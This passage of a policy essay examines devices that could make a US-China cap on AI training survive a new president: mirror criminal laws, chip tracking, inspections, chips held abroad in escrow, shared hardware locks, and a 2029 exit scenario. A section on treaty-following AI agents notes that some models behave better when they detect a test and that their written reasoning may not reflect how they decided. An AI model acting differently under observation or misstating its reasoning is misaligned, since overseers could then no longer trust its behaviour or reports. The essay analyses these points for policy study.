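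They expect such a package to work better when rivals are uncertain about American capabilities and intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival will strike if it puts the danger of American domination above 10%. If it is certain that AI can deliver domination and that the United States will get there first, and it sees a 60% chance that a future American government would use AI to dominate it, it would take nine measures, each cutting the remaining chance by a fifth, to bring the danger below 10%. If it gives the first two points a 50% chance each, the danger starts at 15% and two such measures are enough.

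Patell and Guest study a promise not to exploit superior AI. A promise not to build it is in some ways easier to make credible. The United States has no overwhelming lead until it breaks the limit, so rivals can still punish a violation. Rivals can also count chips and data centres, which is easier than judging what a government would do with a system it already has.

The promise not to build is harder to keep in another respect. A restrained government in the model gives up nothing by leaving its rivals alone, and it keeps all the economic benefits of AI. Under a limit, even an entirely peaceful government forgoes medicines and growth that better systems might bring, so a new president could want to leave without being aggressive. The argument about sunk costs still applies, and so does the advice on secret programmes, because a government could hide a forbidden training run in one.

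### Laws and political bargains

Approval by both parties makes it awkward for either to campaign against a treaty. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group to observe arms talks with the Soviet Union, which gave senators some stake in the results before they voted. But the ABM and INF treaties both ended even though the Senate had approved them almost unanimously.

A criminal law that mirrors the treaty could bind American companies even after a president withdrew from it. Congress would write the treaty's limits on AI into the criminal code, with prison terms for executives, and leave out any clause ending the law when the treaty ends. For example, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which George H. W. Bush signed in 1990, makes developing a biological weapon punishable by life in prison, and it would remain in force if the United States left the Biological Weapons Convention.

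Such a law also gives companies a reason to worry about a later president. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so executives who broke the cap in 2030 could face trial under a president who took office in 2033. A president can pardon past crimes but not future ones, so the executives would have to break the cap first and trust that a pardon would follow.

The TikTok law shows how this could fail. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, but they restored the app to their stores within four weeks, relying on the attorney general's written assurance that they would not be liable. Executives might be harder to reassure if they faced prison.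 Congress could also let AI companies sue a competitor that exceeded the cap, since a developer that obeyed the law and lost customers would have a concrete injury to bring to court.

Congress could bar the president from withdrawing from an AI agreement without its approval, as it did for NATO in 2023. Whether the Constitution allows such a limit is unsettled, so the law would probably delay a determined president rather than stop one.

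Some limits last because companies profit from them. In 2016 governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment to phase down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. American chemical companies had invested in substitutes and lobbied for the change. In December 2020 Trump signed a law cutting the same gases, and two years later the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. An AI limit might win similar support from companies that sell monitoring equipment or build products on permitted models. IFP, an American think tank, proposed in an August 2026 report that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification tools, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive at least $84 million a year.

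Frontier AI companies would probably still gain more from ending the limit, and that gain would grow as chips and methods improved. Agencies are vulnerable too. In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, within months, although it had existed since 1961 and had a basis in statute.

Taking matching steps limits how much either side risks. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed nothing, and either could have stopped if the other had. American officials later accused Russia of not finishing its share, but the arrangement had no inspections, so nobody could check.

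Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their ban on superintelligence, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. The two countries might exchange lists of large data centres, admit inspectors to a few of them, and then stop the largest training runs for several months. If one side dropped out, the other would lose little. But a new president could easily reverse such steps, so they suit a pause better than a permanent ban.

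### Inspection and chip tracking

Inspectors can reveal secret breaches and also notice when a country is preparing to leave an agreement openly. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and station inspectors in data centres. Inspectors would also interview researchers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the technology.

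The United States does not yet track even the chips it exports. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking where their chips are. Legis1 counted 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers, and a House committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

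The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill also has weaknesses as a model for a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it accepts "periodic" audits, while only surprise visits would stop a company from moving chips out before inspectors arrived. The bill also covers only exported chips, and China would want to know about chips in the United States, such as those in Texas and Virginia.

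Better tools for verifying compliance are some way from being ready. IFP describes devices that infer a data centre's activity from its power use, and spot checks that rerun a small sample of its work. Another idea is for an AI system to inspect confidential records, report only whether a breach has occurred and then erase its memory. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification. An agreement made soon would have to rely on human inspectors and intelligence agencies.

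Inspectors' work would also get harder each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, after a little over four years, or about one presidential term, a training run at their cap of 10^24 operations would achieve what initially took 10^26. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training, though research is harder to monitor than chips.

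### Hardware abroad, escrow and shared keys

The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it broke an agreement to limit AI, the host could switch the chips off, seize them or destroy them. Patell and Guest suggest this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until a promise has been kept. An aggressive government could wait to get an ordinary deposit of money back and then break its word, but chips can stay abroad indefinitely because they remain useful there.

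Keeping chips abroad also directly slows a breach of a promise not to build. If a fraction *f* of a country's chips is out of reach, a training run that would take *T* months on all of them takes *T*/(1 − *f*) months on the rest. With four-fifths of the chips abroad, a three-month run would take 15 months. Better methods would erode this protection too. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years the fifth left at home could do 1.8 times as much training as the whole stock could at the start, so both countries would have to keep tightening the limits on computing at home.

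Keeping American chips in a third country needs no new technology, since American companies already run data centres abroad. Finding a host is the difficulty. China would doubt that an American ally would act against Washington, and the United States would not want its chips in a country that China could pressure. The host would also have physical control of hardware that both great powers wanted.

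Governments that distrusted each other have used escrow before. On 19 January 1981, the day before Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter, the United States and Iran agreed to exchange frozen Iranian assets for 52 American hostages. Nearly $8 billion went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Algeria released the money after the hostages had left Iran. After a review, Reagan's administration carried out the rest of the bargain, which included a tribunal for commercial claims and a fund of Iranian money to pay successful American claimants. The bargain is a good precedent for surviving a change of president, although the main exchange took only a day and the money at stake was Iran's.

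A deposit may also be too small to keep a country to its pledge. Russia had around $300 billion of reserves in Western countries in February 2022, and it invaded Ukraine anyway. Its leaders may not have expected to lose access to the money, but the gains from advanced AI could look even larger than those from the invasion. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A country with a decisive advantage might also take its deposit back by force, although the host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack.

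Locks built into AI chips would give rivals more direct control. Each chip might need a new digital permit every few weeks to join a large training run, and the permit would work only if several governments signed it. If the United States broke the agreement, China could withhold its signature. Finke describes this kind of shared control but assumes it will not be ready, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that related hardware could take several years to develop.

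Nuclear weapons have had code locks since the 1960s, but these stop unauthorised officers, not the government that holds the codes. Shared keys would have to restrain the government too, and they face opposition in both the United States and China. The text of the Chip Security Act cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch", according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its chips. Any lock would probably have to block only large training runs, so that neither government could shut down the other's hospitals or banks in a crisis.

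Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect automatically, such as cutting power to military data centres after an American first strike. An AI limit could use a forbidden training run as the trigger. Politicians would be unable to waive the penalty, but a false alarm or forged signal could trigger it against a country that had kept its word.

### AI systems that follow treaties

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that governments use agents that follow instructions unless this would breach a chosen treaty. Before accepting a task, an agent would look for relevant articles of the treaty, work out how they applied and estimate the chance of a breach. If that chance were above an agreed level, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

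If AI systems refused to help breach a limit on AI, the limit could be more likely to outlast an election, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A company that wanted to exceed the limit would have to retrain these systems first or work without its most productive tools. An election would not change how the systems behaved, and a breach would become harder to organise as governments came to depend on them.

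Some evidence suggests that AI can handle the legal reasoning. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a 2025 international law competition for students, the judges gave them average to superior marks, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the arguments' organisation. Reliability is a bigger problem, because some models behave better when they detect a test, and the reasoning a model writes out is not always what produced its answer. China would also need proof that the agents in American data centres were the ones it had inspected. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse.

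Even AI agents that perfectly followed American treaty obligations would protect a treaty more against breach than against withdrawal. Once the United States had lawfully left the treaty, the agents would have no reason to refuse tasks it had prohibited. Negotiators could make the agents follow the text whether or not the country was still legally bound by it, but few presidents would agree to use such agents.

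### Whether a state can dismantle what it built

All these devices face the objection that they add nothing to the promise if the United States can dismantle them whenever it chooses. Congress can repeal its own laws, engineers who designed a lock can design a chip without one, and a great power can take its hardware back from a small host country.

This is correct about permanence, but a rival may need only enough time to respond. Let *N* be the notice period, *D* the extra time it takes to dismantle the devices, and *R* the time the rival needs to catch up once it knows what is happening. The departing country's head start is then

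*R* − (*N* + *D*)

If *R* is ten months and *N* is six, a country with no devices to dismantle gets a four-month head start. Devices that take four months to remove would eliminate that head start. The formula assumes that the rival sees the removal begin. If engineers could remove the devices in secret, the delay *D* would protect nobody, so a device that is conspicuous to remove may be more useful than a stronger one that can be removed unnoticed.

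Scher and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. They estimate that if governments scrapped AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need to develop superintelligence. They would keep the chips so that people can still use existing AI, even though this makes a breach much faster and gives inspectors more to do.

Delay is less useful if a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, or if the rival has no good response. But it also gives American opponents of an exit time to sue, change minds or win an election.

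### A new president in 2029

Suppose Trump and Xi sign a permanent cap on training in 2027, the Senate approves it, and the president who takes office on 20 January 2029 wants to leave. The treaty requires six months' notice. A forbidden training run would take three months on all the large clusters that American companies use.

In the hypothetical version with commitment devices, Congress has passed a law that mirrors the treaty and has barred withdrawal without its consent. Inspectors work in both countries, and each country keeps four-fifths of its large-scale AI chips in a neutral state. The treaty forbids member countries from replacing those chips at home. If one country leaves, it waits a year to get its chips back, while the other gets its own back at once. None of these terms requires new technology.

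| Date | Without the devices | With the devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2029 | The president gives notice | Congress refuses consent; the president gives notice anyway, and opponents sue |
| February to July | Companies prepare; China cannot tell whether forbidden training has begun | Companies prepare, but inspectors can report any early start |
| 1 August 2029 | The treaty and the law behind it lapse; training begins | The treaty ends, but the mirror law still forbids the run; the host cuts off American access |
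| 1 November 2029 | The run is complete | A company that ignored the law has finished a fifth of the run |
| 1 March 2030 | | Earliest finish, using a new data centre built in four months |
| 1 November 2030 | | Finish using only the chips left at home |

The hardware alone would delay the president by four to 12 months. The lower figure assumes a company matches the construction record that Finke cites, although the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale takes 12 months. Suppose China, which has fewer chips, starts a similar run on 1 August 2029 and needs six months. Without the devices, the United States would finish three months before China. With them, it would finish one to nine months after China, so leaving would no longer put it ahead.

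The mirror law might add much more delay or almost none. Repeal would normally need 60 Senate votes, and a cautious company might refuse to train above the cap until Congress repealed the law, even if the Justice Department promised not to enforce it. But once China had resumed training, members of both parties would be under great pressure to lift the cap on American companies, and the law would probably not last long.

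The president could also skip the notice and quietly tell companies that nobody would enforce the cap. China might then learn of this only when an American company released a surprisingly capable system. Inspectors would give China a good chance of finding out during the training run, and most of the chips would still be abroad.

Senators in 2027 would make the same calculation and might reject terms that put the United States behind China after a lawful exit. China might also try to provoke an American withdrawal to get its own chips back first. A milder treaty could return both countries' chips on the same day, a year after either left. That would preserve the American lead but postpone the race. The chips would return only a few months before the November 2030 midterm elections.

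A one-year pause signed in 2027 would end before the new president took office in 2029, so it would need inspectors but little else from this list. A permanent ban would have to survive that change of president, another possible one in 2033, and every later one. The laws might grow stronger as companies adapted to them, but the hardware limits would weaken unless both governments kept updating them.
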